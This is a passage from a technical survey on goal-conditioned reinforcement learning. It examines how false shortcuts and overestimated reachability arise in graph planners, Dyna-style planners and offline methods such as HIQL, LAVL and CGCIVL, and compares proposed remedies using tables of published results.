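Suppose the 1,000 states lie along a corridor and the agent has to get from one end to the other. About half of the false shortcuts point toward the target, and nearly all of those would shorten the planned route. The planner searches for the shortest route, so it will almost certainly use some of them. Even with an error rate of one in a million, which leaves about one false shortcut in the whole graph, that shortcut has roughly a 50% chance of pointing toward the target and entering the plan.

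Overestimating a distance has less effect than underestimating it, because the search avoids edges that look too long. The search therefore favours underestimates, as does bootstrapping from the best next action. An underestimate does little harm if it only decides between routes of similar length, but one that creates a false shortcut may send the agent into a wall.

### Search on the Replay Buffer

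Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, called these edges "wormholes". Their planner takes its nodes from the agent's memory of past observations, so it never plans through a nonexistent state. It estimates distances with a bootstrapped histogram like the one Zhao and colleagues later used. The planner leaves edges to both distant and unreachable states out of the graph, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. When Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the histogram with an ordinary distance estimate, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

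In tests of the method in simulated houses, the agent saw a panorama of four images and moved north, south, east or west. It succeeded if it came within one metre of the target in at most 100 steps. It reached about 90% of targets up to 20 steps away, while the success rates of four earlier methods dropped quickly with distance. In 22 houses not seen in training, the agent used 1,000 random observations from each house as the nodes of its graph. It reached almost 80% of targets 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. Without the graph, the same policy reached under 20% at 10 steps and almost none at 20.

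A comparison with an earlier graph planner, semi-parametric topological memory (SPTM), suggests that accurate distances were the main reason for the planner's success. When Eysenbach and colleagues used SPTM's policy to travel between their own planner's waypoints, the success rate didn't change. But their distances were better at predicting whether the policy would arrive than SPTM's, which were learned from random behaviour. The area under the precision–recall curve was 22% higher for their distances.

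Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of three value networks and combined their estimates to remove false shortcuts. This raised success by 10–20% for targets at least 10 steps away. They expected the largest gain at these distances because a planner has more chances to use a false shortcut on a long route.

Taking the largest of the three estimates worked about as well as taking the average. With the largest, the planner keeps a false shortcut only if all three networks make the mistake. The average can be nearly as strict when the cut-off is low. If one network estimates 2 steps and the other two each estimate 20, the average is 14, far above the cut-off of 3 that Eysenbach and colleagues used.

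### Why an ensemble can share an error

If the three networks made independent errors, each on one pair in 10,000, all three would be wrong on about one pair in a trillion. A graph of 1,000 states would then almost certainly contain no false shortcuts. But if one in ten of each network's errors had a cause that affected all three networks, about 10 of the original 100 false shortcuts would survive, and adding more networks would not remove them.

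The networks' errors are likely to have common causes because the networks learn from the same data with the same loss. In the two-room world, the data contain no trip from B back to A, and if a cell in A looks like a cell in B, all three networks may estimate that the cells are one step apart. The networks differ mainly in their random starting weights, so their disagreement can reveal errors that depend on those weights but not errors that the shared data cause in all of them.

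Eysenbach and colleagues saw a related effect when they made the three networks share image-processing layers to speed up training. The networks' errors on distant pairs became strongly correlated, and the false shortcuts returned.

A planner can also reduce the number of errors by comparing fewer pairs. When Eysenbach and colleagues cut the graph from 1,000 observations to 100, success did not noticeably fall. A graph of 100 observations has only 9,900 ordered pairs, so an error rate of 0.01% leaves about one false shortcut instead of 100. But removing observations at random can leave gaps, especially at a doorway that few stored observations show.

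### Merging states in Sparse Graphical Memory

In *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020) chose more carefully which states to keep. They measured how often planners fail in ViZDoom, a maze seen through the agent's first-person camera. Many of its walls look the same, so the estimator can rate two distant places as neighbours. In one failed plan, most of the waypoints were close together, but one edge connected two identical walls in different parts of the maze.

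Their rule discards a new state if it is interchangeable with a stored one, both as a starting point and as a target. For two states s₁ and s₂, it requires

max over w of |d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ, and

max over w of |d(w, s₁) − d(w, s₂)| ≤ τ,

where d is the estimated distance, w is any waypoint and τ is a tolerance. Consider the last cell before the one-way door and the first cell behind it. They may look alike, but only the first leads back to the far corner of A, so accurate distances would keep both cells in the graph.

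Emmons and colleagues prove that merging lengthens a route with k edges by at most 2kτ. In their simplest maze, τ is 5 and no edge may be longer than 10, so the bound allows a ten-edge route of 100 steps to double in length. They also bound the difference from the true length, but only if every estimated distance has an error of at most ε. A false shortcut between places 200 steps apart makes ε almost 200, and one through a solid wall can make it infinite, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the most harmful errors.

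The rule also relies on the estimates it is supposed to protect. If the estimator confuses two distant walls in both directions, the rule discards one of them, and the graph then has no node there, which may leave part of the maze without a route. Emmons and colleagues show one such distant view that passed the test in a set of examples from Safety Gym, another simulated maze.

A planner can limit false shortcuts before the agent starts to travel by keeping only the edges from each node to its nearest few successors. The number of possible false shortcuts then grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically. But the planner chooses the nearest successors by estimated distance, so it can still keep a false shortcut whose estimated length is very short.

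In ViZDoom, they also make the distances pessimistic. To compare two images, they group each with the images up to two steps before and after it, estimate the distance for every pair across the two groups (up to 25 pairs), and keep the largest. This helps because two walls may look identical while the views on the way to them often differ. It removed many false positives but not all. It can also make real neighbours look too far apart, because the most distant frames in two recordings of the same walk are four steps apart.

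### Removing edges that the agent fails to travel

The last step, clean-up, tests the graph in the environment. The agent picks random targets and follows its plans. If it fails to reach the next waypoint within a set number of steps, the planner deletes that edge and makes a new plan. In Safety Gym, this made far more difference than the choice of nodes:

| How the planner selects nodes | Success before clean-up | After 1 million steps of clean-up |
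|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| By the similarity of images | 31.8% | 77.0% |
| By incoming distances | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| By outgoing distances | 28.7% | 86.8% |
| By distances in both directions | 38.2% | 92.9% |

Before clean-up, the best and worst methods are less than 10 points apart. Afterwards the gap is 28 points, so a good choice of nodes seems to matter mainly because it makes clean-up more effective. (Emmons and colleagues also give 96.6% for the final result in their text.)

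In a maze with thin walls, where points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues succeeded only 28% of the time after 400,000 steps of clean-up. Sparse Graphical Memory reached 100% with the same amount of clean-up. The graph built by the first method was larger and had too many false edges to test one by one. In ViZDoom, a graph of all 20,100 stored images had 1.7 million edges, so testing each edge once, at up to 10 steps per attempt, could take 17 million steps.

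In ViZDoom, the sparse graph reached 60.7% of targets overall after 114,000 steps of clean-up, compared with 55.0% for the full graph without clean-up. But for the most distant targets, the full graph reached 35% and the sparse graph only 26%. Emmons and colleagues attribute the remaining failures at long distances to places that look alike. Missing nodes or wrongly deleted edges might also contribute, but the success rates alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

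### How many failures should remove an edge?

Sparse Graphical Memory deletes an edge after one failed trip, with the same trade-off as dropping a practice target after a few failures. If a route has ten real edges and the policy succeeds on each 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails and is deleted.

The number of failures to require before treating an edge as false depends on how common false edges are. Suppose false edges always fail and real ones fail 10% of the time, independently on each trip. The table gives the probability that an edge is false after a run of failures.

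| Failures in a row | If 1 in 50 edges is false | If half of the edges are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 91% |
| 2 | 67% | 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% |

If few edges are false, deleting an edge after one failure usually removes a real one. An edge that makes a long route much shorter may be more likely to be false, because the search favors shortcuts, including those created by errors. A planner could therefore delete an edge after one failure if it replaces a long detour, but wait for three failures if it joins two states with many other connections between them. Neither rule helps if the policy fails for the same reason each time, such as clipping the same door frame. Repeated failures then show that this policy can't use the edge, but a better policy might be able to.

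As with a dropped target, the agent no longer tries a deleted edge, so the planner has no new data on whether the improved policy can now follow it. Emmons and colleagues give no rule for restoring edges. Occasionally retesting deleted edges would recover some that the policy can now follow, but would also cause more failed trips.

Later planners also have to learn from attempts, particularly if they use nodes the agent hasn't visited. Breadth-First Exploration on Adaptive Grid (Yoon et al., 2024) places nodes on a predefined grid over the space of targets. Some of these nodes can fall inside walls, which never happens when the nodes are states the agent has visited.

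Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, make unreliable edges longer instead of deleting them. For an edge from v₁ to v₂, the new length is

d(v₁, v₂) × max(1, c · ρ(v₂)),

where ρ(v₂) is the number of failed episodes in the grid cell around v₂, divided by the number of visits to that cell. The constant c controls the strength of the penalty, and 5 worked best in their tests. Failure ratios up to 20% then change nothing, and a ratio of 60% triples the length. A 10-step edge into a narrow passage would cost 30, so the planner would prefer a 25-step detour. If there is no detour, it can still send the agent through the passage.

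An edge can therefore recover, but perhaps slowly. After 60 failures in 100 visits, the agent needs another 200 visits without a failure before the ratio falls to 20% and the edge regains its normal length. The agent may never make those visits if the planner keeps choosing a detour.

The rule works better for places where the agent often gets stuck than for false shortcuts. With c = 5, the length can grow at most fivefold, so a false shortcut with an estimated length of 2 never gets longer than 10. If the only real route takes 100 steps, the planner will keep choosing the false one. Branch-aware planning, by contrast, can be too strict, because it removes an edge if even one recorded outcome is a dead end for the target.

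Strict Subgoal Execution has a second way to learn from failures. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal, and the graph search finds a route to it. If the agent doesn't arrive, the episode ends and training records a return of zero for that subgoal. A separate record gives credit for the last waypoint the agent reached, so the high-level policy learns both which subgoal failed and how far along the route the agent got.

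Hwang and colleagues tested these parts in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot has to collect two keys before it goes to the final target. When they replaced the failure records with hindsight relabelling or ordinary records, the agent didn't learn the task. Without the longer edges, it still learned the task, but less well. Both full versions of the method did better than seven earlier planners on nine tasks, with five training runs each.

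Hwang and colleagues recognise that the failure records can make the agent too cautious. They add an exploration policy that chooses the final target, the best-rated subgoal or a rarely visited place, each a third of the time. This gives the agent another chance at places it failed to reach early in training.

### How imagined states corrupt real values

Errors can also pass from a planner into the estimator. Eysenbach and colleagues tried using the graph's shortest path as a training label whenever it was shorter than the estimator's own prediction. Learning slowed and sometimes failed to converge. They suspected that the change made the estimated differences in distance between actions less accurate, even if the distance estimates improved. With these labels, the estimator would also learn false shortcuts from the graph.

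Dyna planners train on imagined steps as a matter of course. A learned model takes a real state s and an action a, predicts a reward r and a next state ŝ, and the planner then makes the usual bootstrapped update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max over a′ of Q(ŝ, a′).

If the model predicts a state that doesn't exist, the agent can never visit that state and correct its value. The value depends on how the programmer initialised the estimates and how the network generalises, but the planning update still uses it to change the value of a real state. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) proposes the hallucinated value hypothesis, which states that moving the values of real states toward those of predicted states that don't exist makes it harder to learn a good policy. Real states that the agent rarely visits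 can cause the same problem, because their values are also poorly trained.

The test world, BorderWorld, is a gridworld with a target in the centre and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. A neural network that has learned that moving west lowers the first coordinate by 1 may predict the same next to the border, which would put the agent inside it. Suppose γ is 0.99 and all values start at 1. The wrong prediction gives moving into the border a value of 0.99, while moving toward a target 20 steps away is worth only about 0.8, so the agent tries to enter the border.

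Real experience corrects this error very slowly. If the agent tries to enter the border and stays where it is, the new label is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and the next imagined step raises the value again. Ordinary bootstrapping also spreads the error inward from cell to cell.

### Testing the hallucinated value hypothesis

Aminmansour and colleagues compared planners that predict future states with planners that predict earlier ones. In a backward planner, the model predicts the previous state from a real state and the action that led to it. The planner can then use the real state's value to update the predicted state's value, so a false value for a predicted state can't directly affect a real state's value.

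| Planner | State it updates | State whose value it copies | Can a real state copy an imagined value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one step at a time | Each state along the imagined path | The next imagined state | Yes |
| Forward, several steps at once | The real starting state | The imagined state at the end | Yes |
| Backward, one step at a time | Each earlier state, which may be real | The state after it, often imagined | Yes |
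| Backward, a single step only | One imagined earlier state | The real state | No |
| Backward, several steps at once | Each earlier state | The real state at the end | No |

The one-step backward planner can make the mistake because its path may go from a real cell into the border and back to a real cell. It then updates the second real cell's value toward the border cell's value. The multi-step version adds up the imagined rewards along the path and uses the value of the real state at its end.

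For BorderWorld, Aminmansour and colleagues set all initial values to 1 and built the false border steps into an otherwise perfect model. The first three planners in the table soon stopped improving, and the last two collected far more reward over 250,000 steps. Maps of the values after 100,000 steps showed that the first three failed because real cells near the border had high values, although the only reward was in the centre.

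This experiment shows that the mechanism can ruin learning, but the researchers created the conditions for it on purpose. They also tested three standard control tasks with models learned from data and values that started out random:

| Task | Planners that copy imagined values | Backward, a single step only | Backward, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | All worse than Q-learning without planning | Better than these | Best |
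| Puddle World | All worse than Q-learning without planning | Also worse than Q-learning | Best |
| CartPole | Two of three better than Q-learning | Better than these | Best |

The results mostly fit the hypothesis, but they don't isolate false values as the cause. Aminmansour and colleagues did not count how many imagined states in these tasks were impossible. The best planner also spreads information about rewards faster, which would help even with a perfect model. This speed matters in Puddle World, where the single-step backward planner avoids imagined values but still did worse than no planning. Copying imagined values doesn't always cancel the benefits of planning, as the CartPole results show.

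When the models continued to learn during training, the multi-step backward planner kept its lead in Catcher and Puddle World, but the differences in CartPole shrank. Continued learning can correct a model that overrates a place, because the agent goes there and collects new data. However, the agent may make poor choices for a long time before the model improves, and the model can become less accurate elsewhere.

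Backward models have their own difficulty because several states can lead to the same one. An agent may be in a cell next to the western border because it stepped west from the neighboring cell, or because it was already there and tried to move into the border. A network trained with squared error may then predict the average of these two previous states, which is half a cell away from each. The planner gives this nonexistent state a value but never copies that value directly into a real state's estimate. The update can still change the estimates for real states nearby because the value estimates share weights.

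### Detours and missing routes

False negatives harm a plan by removing edges. Where many routes exist, the search finds another, and the agent may lose only a few steps. At a bottleneck, the same error can remove the only route. Suppose ten edges pass through a doorway and the estimator has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about one in 10 million. The chance is 4% with two edges, as a sparse graph might have, and 20% with one.

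Setting the cut-off for edges means trading one kind of error against the other, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on it. If the cut-off was too low, the search found no path to the target, and the agent fell back on its ordinary policy, which rarely reaches distant targets. If it was too high, more pairs with underestimated distances entered the graph. Making the distance estimates higher, and so more pessimistic, has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. It removes false shortcuts but can also break real routes.

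A missing edge is harder to discover than a false one, because an agent that takes a detour still arrives and sees no sign that a shorter route existed. Aminmansour and colleagues point out a similar problem in Dyna planners, where a falsely low value can make the agent avoid an action, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the model.

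## How can errors be limited when the agent learns from a fixed dataset?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test whether it can reach a target by trying. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy can exploit overestimated values, and that there is no new experience to correct them. The agent has only the recorded trajectories, which for many pairs of state and target don't show whether the target can be reached from that state.

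In the earlier example, one trajectory goes from a corner of room A to the doorway (6 steps) and another goes from the doorway to a table in room B (4 steps). The data contains neither the full trip from corner to table nor the trip back. The agent can stitch the two trajectories together to get from corner to table, but the one-way door makes the return trip impossible.

*Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a state-target pair in-trajectory if some trajectory visits the state and later the target, and cross-trajectory otherwise. A pair is connected if a chain of recorded steps leads from the state to the target. The trip from corner to table is therefore cross-trajectory but connected, and the trip back is unconnected. These terms describe the dataset, so the return trip would be unconnected but possible if the door were an ordinary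 one that no recorded agent had used to go back.

In continuous environments, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so stitching them depends on the network giving similar estimates to nearby states. But positions on opposite sides of a thin wall are also nearby, so this generalisation can produce false positives.

### OGBench

Most recent work in this setting uses OGBench, a benchmark that Park, Frans and colleagues published in 2025. In some of its tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot has to reach distant positions in a maze. The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the humanoid may need thousands of steps to cross a giant one. In other tasks, a robot arm moves cubes or operates drawers, windows and locks. The usual score is the average success rate over five start-target pairs, with 50 attempts at each.

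As in the teleporter mazes, "navigate" datasets contain long trips and "stitch" datasets contain only short ones. The long trips come from a noisy expert policy that repeatedly travelled to random positions in the maze. The robot-arm data come from scripted policies that handled objects at random.

### The expectile loss

Q-learning's choice of the best next action favours overestimates, and a fixed dataset makes this worse, because the values of actions that no trajectory contains are guesses. *HIQL* and related methods avoid these actions by training on recorded steps with the expectile loss. With u as the label minus the current estimate, the loss is

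L(u) = κu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − κ)u² if u < 0.

If κ is 0.9, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles near the highest labels in the data. This approximates the value of the best recorded action without evaluating any unrecorded ones.

The table shows where the estimate settles in two cases. In the first, two recorded actions lead to equally common labels of −5 and −15. In the second, the target is unreachable and the correct label is −100, but one of five recorded steps has a label of −3 because it leads to a state with a falsely high value.

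| κ | Labels −5 and −15 | Four labels of −100 and one of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary average) | −10 | −80.6 |
| 0.7 | −8 | −64.3 |
| 0.9 | −6 | −32.8 |

In the first case, the loss correctly moves the estimate toward the value of the better action, but in the second it makes a false positive worse. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, a value of −32.8 corresponds to a target about 40 steps away, and −80.6 to one about 163 steps away. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) likewise attributes these methods' overestimation of unconnected pairs to the optimism of the expectile loss.

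The loss can also raise value estimates because of lucky outcomes rather than good actions. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes the original version, implicit Q-learning, which trains two networks. The first learns the value of each action with an ordinary squared loss, so it averages over chance outcomes. The second applies the expectile loss to those averages, which gives more weight to the better actions.

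Goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL) has only one network and applies the expectile loss directly to the next states. If a single action leads to labels of −5 or −15 with equal probability, the correct value is −10, but GCIVL with κ = 0.9 estimates −6. This error doesn't occur in a deterministic environment, where the differences between labels come only from the choice of action.

### Values that leak through walls

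*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) mapped the values that GCIVL learned for a large ant maze with stitch data. States a short straight-line distance from the target had high values even when a wall was in the way and the real route was long. The values from quasimetric learning followed the corridors instead.

The two methods differ in both their network and their training objective. GCIVL uses a plain network, which takes the state and target as inputs and has no built-in notion of distance. Quasimetric learning uses a network that always obeys the triangle inequality. To separate the two causes, Kang and colleagues swapped the networks:

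| Training objective | Plain network | Quasimetric network |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | Values leak through walls | Much less leakage |
| Quasimetric learning | Fails to learn useful values | Values follow the corridors |

They conclude that the network, not the quasimetric objective, prevents the leakage. The top row of the table supports this, because changing only the network reduced the leakage. The bottom row is weaker evidence, because the quasimetric objective failed altogether with a plain network. The success rates also suggest that the objective helps in mazes, where GCIVL with a quasimetric network still did worse than full quasimetric learning.

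Contrastive learning also leaked when its score was an inner product of two vectors. When the score was a distance between vectors, Kang and colleagues saw little leakage but many small, irregular errors. Two more methods that bootstrap from recorded data also leaked with plain networks.

Leakage may become more likely at the discounts that long trips need. To test this, Kang and colleagues measured how often later states had higher values than earlier ones along an expert's route to the target. Random values would score 0.5. As the discount approached 1, the plain network's score fell, in some cases close to 0.5. Lowering the discount isn't practical in giant mazes, which need discounts above 0.995 for information about the target to travel far enough. The measure covers only states along one good route, so a high score doesn't rule out false positives behind a wall.

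### A distance in a learned space

Kang and colleagues propose a network that turns the state into one vector and the target into another, and uses the distance between them as the estimate:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

The network can place points on opposite sides of a wall far apart in this learned space, even if their coordinates are almost the same. The functions φ_S and φ_G differ, so the distance from one point to another need not equal the distance back. The full method, Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL), trains this network with the expectile loss and adds a policy that chooses subgoals. In some tasks, LAVL also penalises large changes in value between consecutive states.

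LAVL scored best or tied for best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over eight training runs. HIQL adds subgoals to GCIVL, and OTA also learns values over groups of steps.

| Dataset | GCIVL | Quasimetric learning | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 50 | 0 | 52 | 95 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 14 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
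| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 1 | 12 | 92 | 83 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Robot arm, several objects | 42 | 5 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

The new network accounts for only part of this gain. In the large ant maze with navigate data, adding it to GCIVL raised success from 16% to 52%. In the giant maze, adding it raised success only from 0% to 1%. The version with subgoals reached 83% there, so better estimates were of little use in that maze without a way to divide the trip.

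The formula also limits how well the network can represent a one-way door. For any two states x and y, with d(x, y) as the estimated distance from x to y, the triangle inequality in the learned space gives

|d(x, y) − d(y, x)| ≤ d(x, x) + d(y, y).

Both terms on the right should be 0, because each is the distance from a state to itself. If they are 0, the distances there and back must be equal. For the network to estimate 10 steps from the corner to the table and at least 100 steps back, the two terms must add up to at least 90. The network can therefore avoid a false positive for the return trip only by overestimating the distance from some state to itself.

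The penalty on changes in value causes a related problem. It applies when one recorded step changes the value for a random target by more than a threshold between 1 and 2. In an ordinary maze, a single step can't change the distance to a target by more than 1. But when the agent walks through the one-way door, a target one step behind it becomes unreachable, and its value should fall from about −1 to −1,000 with a discount of 0.999. The penalty pushes the values before and after that step closer together. In the giant point maze with stitch data, the penalty raised LAVL's success rate from 35% to 95%, but that maze has no one-way passages.

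### Treating unseen actions as failures

Conservative methods lower the estimates for anything the data don't support. Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Models*, applied this idea to robots that receive a picture of the desired result. Their estimator gives the probability of reaching the target after an action. For each recorded step, training minimises

(Q(s, a, g) − y)² + Q(s, ã, g)².

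Here a is the recorded action and y is its label, which is 1 if the step reaches the target and otherwise the discounted estimate at the next state. The second term pushes the estimate for an unseen action ã toward 0, on the assumption that leaving the recorded path means missing the target. Training draws ã mostly from actions with high current estimates, where a false positive would do the most harm.

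Suppose one trajectory in the dataset goes from a corner to a doorway, and a second goes from the doorway to a table. Relabelling within single trajectories would never teach the agent to go from the corner to the table. Chebotar and colleagues therefore also assign random targets from the whole dataset. When the first trajectory is assigned the table as its target, the label at its end is the current estimate of how reachable the table is from the doorway. Training on the second trajectory raises that estimate, and bootstrapping passes the increase back to the corner.

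Chebotar and colleagues trained on more than 800,000 episodes from seven physical robot arms. The robots placed an object in a container in 66% of trials with this chaining and in 8% without it. Q-learning with hindsight relabelling and no conservative term never succeeded on the physical robots. In simulation, they also tried labelling random targets as failures, and the agent learned only the simplest of four tasks. They suggest that most random targets were too unrelated to the trajectory to be instructive. Such labels also treat every stitched route as impossible, which may have contributed to the poor result.

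Lowering the values of unseen actions helps less when the target can't be reached. If the agent is in room B and the target is in A, the recorded actions also fail to reach it, but the second term doesn't lower their values. Their labels still depend on the estimated value of the next state, so a false value can decay as slowly as in the two-state room.

### Penalising pairs from different trajectories

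Ke and colleagues lower the values of the pairs themselves. They illustrate the problem with three states and a target. The recorded steps lead from s₁ through s₂ to the target. They also lead from s₁ to s₃, which has no recorded route to the target. Each step gives a reward of −1. If the network starts with a value of 0 for s₃, no label corrects it. The route through s₃ then appears to take one step, while the real route through s₂ takes two. The agent chooses s₃, and the value of s₁ also becomes too high.

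Training on more random pairs did not help GCIVL in an experiment by Ke and colleagues, who varied the share α of targets that came from the same trajectory as the state. In a large point maze with navigate data, the agent did best when all targets came from that trajectory. With stitch data, it failed at every setting they tried.

Their method, CGCIVL, adds a penalty to the expectile loss:

loss = expectile loss + η × average of V(s, g) over random targets g.

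Minimising this loss lowers the value of every pair that the second term samples. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. Ke and colleagues derive how far the values fall under a fixed policy, assuming unbiased labels:

estimated V(s, g) = true V(s, g) − η · E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, g)], where

R(s, g) = p_rand(g) / (α p_traj(g | s) + (1 − α) p_rand(g)).

Here p_rand is the probability of drawing g at random from the dataset, and p_traj is the probability of drawing it from later in the same trajectory. With 1,000 trajectories of 100 states and α = 0.5, a random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a given state. For a state in the middle of a trajectory, a draw from the rest of that trajectory has about a 1 in 50 chance of picking a given later state. R is then about 0.001 for an in-trajectory pair and 2 for a cross-trajectory pair. The penalty therefore has little effect on in-trajectory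 pairs, but it applies to cross-trajectory pairs whether or not the goal can be reached by combining parts of different trajectories.

To protect reachable targets from the penalty, Ke and colleagues train a second, quasimetric network that copies the first network's values, and they apply the penalty to this second network. By the triangle inequality, its distance from corner to table can't exceed the distance from corner to doorway plus the distance from doorway to table. Those two distances are barely penalised because each is between states in the same trajectory. An extra loss term pulls the first network toward the second on random pairs. Ke and colleagues do not impose the triangle inequality on the first network because intermediate values during bootstrapping need not obey it.

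### How strong should the penalty be?

The two trajectories through the doorway show the difficulty. With α = 0.5, no discount and no quasimetric network, the penalty adds 2η to the estimated distance at each cross-trajectory step. The trip from corner to table has six such steps before it joins the second trajectory, so the penalty raises its estimated length from 10 to 10 + 12η.

The false positive is the trip from the table back to the corner, which the network wrongly estimates at 3 steps. If the program stored each estimate separately and the trajectory ended at the table, even a weak penalty would eventually remove this error, because no label would pull the estimate back down. But in a network, training on other pairs can keep the estimate low. Suppose it settles at 3 + 40η, and the agent treats any target with an estimate of 30 or more as unreachable.

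| Penalty strength η | Impossible trip, table to corner | Valid trip, corner to table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | False positive |
| 0.5 | 23 | 16 | False positive |
| 1 | 43 | 22 | Both correct |
| 2 | 83 | 34 | False negative |

Any strength between about 0.68 and 1.67 removes the false positive and keeps the valid route. A longer route has no such range. If the corner is 30 steps from the doorway and the table another 20 steps beyond it, the valid trip has an estimate of 50 + 60η. This is higher than the impossible trip's estimate of 3 + 40η at every strength, so no cut-off can reject the impossible trip and keep the valid one.

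If the triangle inequality holds exactly, the valid trip stays at about 30 + 20 = 50 steps, and any penalty above about 1.2 makes the impossible trip look longer than the valid one. This requires accurate estimates for both parts of the route and no remaining false short link from B to A, because the triangle inequality would spread that error too.

If the door is ordinary, the same penalty produces a false negative for the return trip. No choice of η gives the right answer in both worlds, because they produce the same data.

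Ke and colleagues found that removing the penalty or making it too strong hurt performance in the giant point maze with both kinds of data. They chose η by testing several values. If they judged those values by success in the environment, the choice depended on attempts that a purely offline agent couldn't make.

### How CGCIVL performed

Kang and colleagues reran CGCIVL with subgoals and learned features on every task, because the published version received the position coordinates directly in some mazes and used a policy without subgoals for some robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. GCIQL is the version of implicit Q-learning with separate action values.

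| Dataset | Best other method in the comparison by Ke and colleagues | CGCIVL, published | CGCIVL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 50 (quasimetric learning) | 81 | 47 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 25 (HIQL) | 36 | 8 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 6 (HIQL) | 34 | 15 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 68 (GCIQL) | 84 | 23 |
| Robot arm, several objects | 51 (GCIQL) | 77 | 56 |
| Robot arm, 3 × 3 puzzle | 95 (GCIQL) | 13 | Not tested |

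The published scores support the penalty most clearly on stitch data, where cross-trajectory pairs matter most. The rerun shows that other choices, such as how the agent turns values into actions, can change a score by more than 60 points. LAVL would lead on 17 of the 22 datasets instead of 20 if the published scores replaced those from the rerun. HIQL's score in the giant ant maze with stitch data is 25% in one paper and 2% in the other.

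The penalty does little to prevent errors caused by luck, because the start and goal of a lucky trip are in the same trajectory. Bae and colleagues report that CGCIVL succeeded in 91% of episodes in an ordinary large ant maze, but in only 29% in the one with random teleporters.

*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler safeguard. When it trains several value networks, it takes the lowest of their values. As with the ensembles in graph planning, this does not remove false positives that all the networks share.

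### Sampling likely targets more often

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* accepts some false positives to avoid losing valid routes. Its method, reachability-weighted sampling (RWS), trains less often on targets that a classifier estimates to be unreachable, without changing the labels.

The classifier's only certain labels are positive. A state and a later state from the same trajectory form a positive example because the agent travelled from one to the other. A state paired with a random target is unlabelled because the target may or may not be reachable. Treating all unlabelled pairs as failures would teach the classifier to reject stitched routes, which join parts of different trajectories.

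RWS instead assumes that a fixed share π of the unlabelled pairs is reachable and subtracts their expected contribution from the loss. The classifier's only input is the pair's learned value. Suppose 10% of the positive pairs and 5% of the unlabelled pairs have values in a certain range. With π = 0.5, the best score for that range is 0.5 × 10/5 = 1. If the classifier treated unlabelled pairs as failures and was trained on equal numbers of positive and unlabelled pairs, the best score would be 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

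The method always sets π to 0.5. If only a fifth of random pairs were reachable, the correct score in this example would be 0.4, so the classifier would overestimate reachability. This overestimate is intentional, because the designers consider a false positive less harmful than ignoring a target the agent could reach.

Each target then gets a sampling weight proportional to e^C, where C is its score. Since C lies between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring target is sampled at most about 2.7 times as often as the lowest-scoring one. If half of the candidates score 0 and half score 1, the share of zero-score targets in training falls from 50% to 27%. The method therefore keeps training on pairs that the classifier wrongly rejects. It also keeps training on many impossible pairs, so bootstrapping can still correct their estimates. But a false positive with a high value gets a high score, and the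 classifier has no other input that could reveal the mistake.

The tests used six simulated tasks in which a robot arm or hand moves an object, with ten training runs each. The datasets mixed expert trajectories with random ones. The table shows the average return (higher is better) for TD3BC, an existing method, with and without RWS.

| Task | Expert share of the data | TD3BC | TD3BC with RWS |
|---|---|---|---|
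| Push an object | 50% | 28.2 | 34.2 |
| Push an object | 10% | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Pick up and place an object | 50% | 28.2 | 31.6 |
| Pick up and place an object | 10% | 3.6 | 23.8 |
| Rotate a block about one axis | 50% | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| Rotate a block about one axis | 10% | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Rotate an egg | 50% | 34.0 | 48.2 |
| Rotate an egg | 10% | 7.8 | 20.7 |

The paper concludes that the benefit shrinks when the dataset contains few expert trajectories. The block rotation results fit this conclusion, but the gain in the pushing and picking tasks was much larger with 10% expert data. RWS helped less with another base method, MCQ, which scored 38.0 on the pushing task without RWS and 38.1 with it.

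These returns don't measure how many false positives remained. In a small two-dimensional maze, the method gave lower weights to an unreachable area than to reachable ones. This is more direct evidence, but it covers only one starting position.

### Do quasimetric constraints help?

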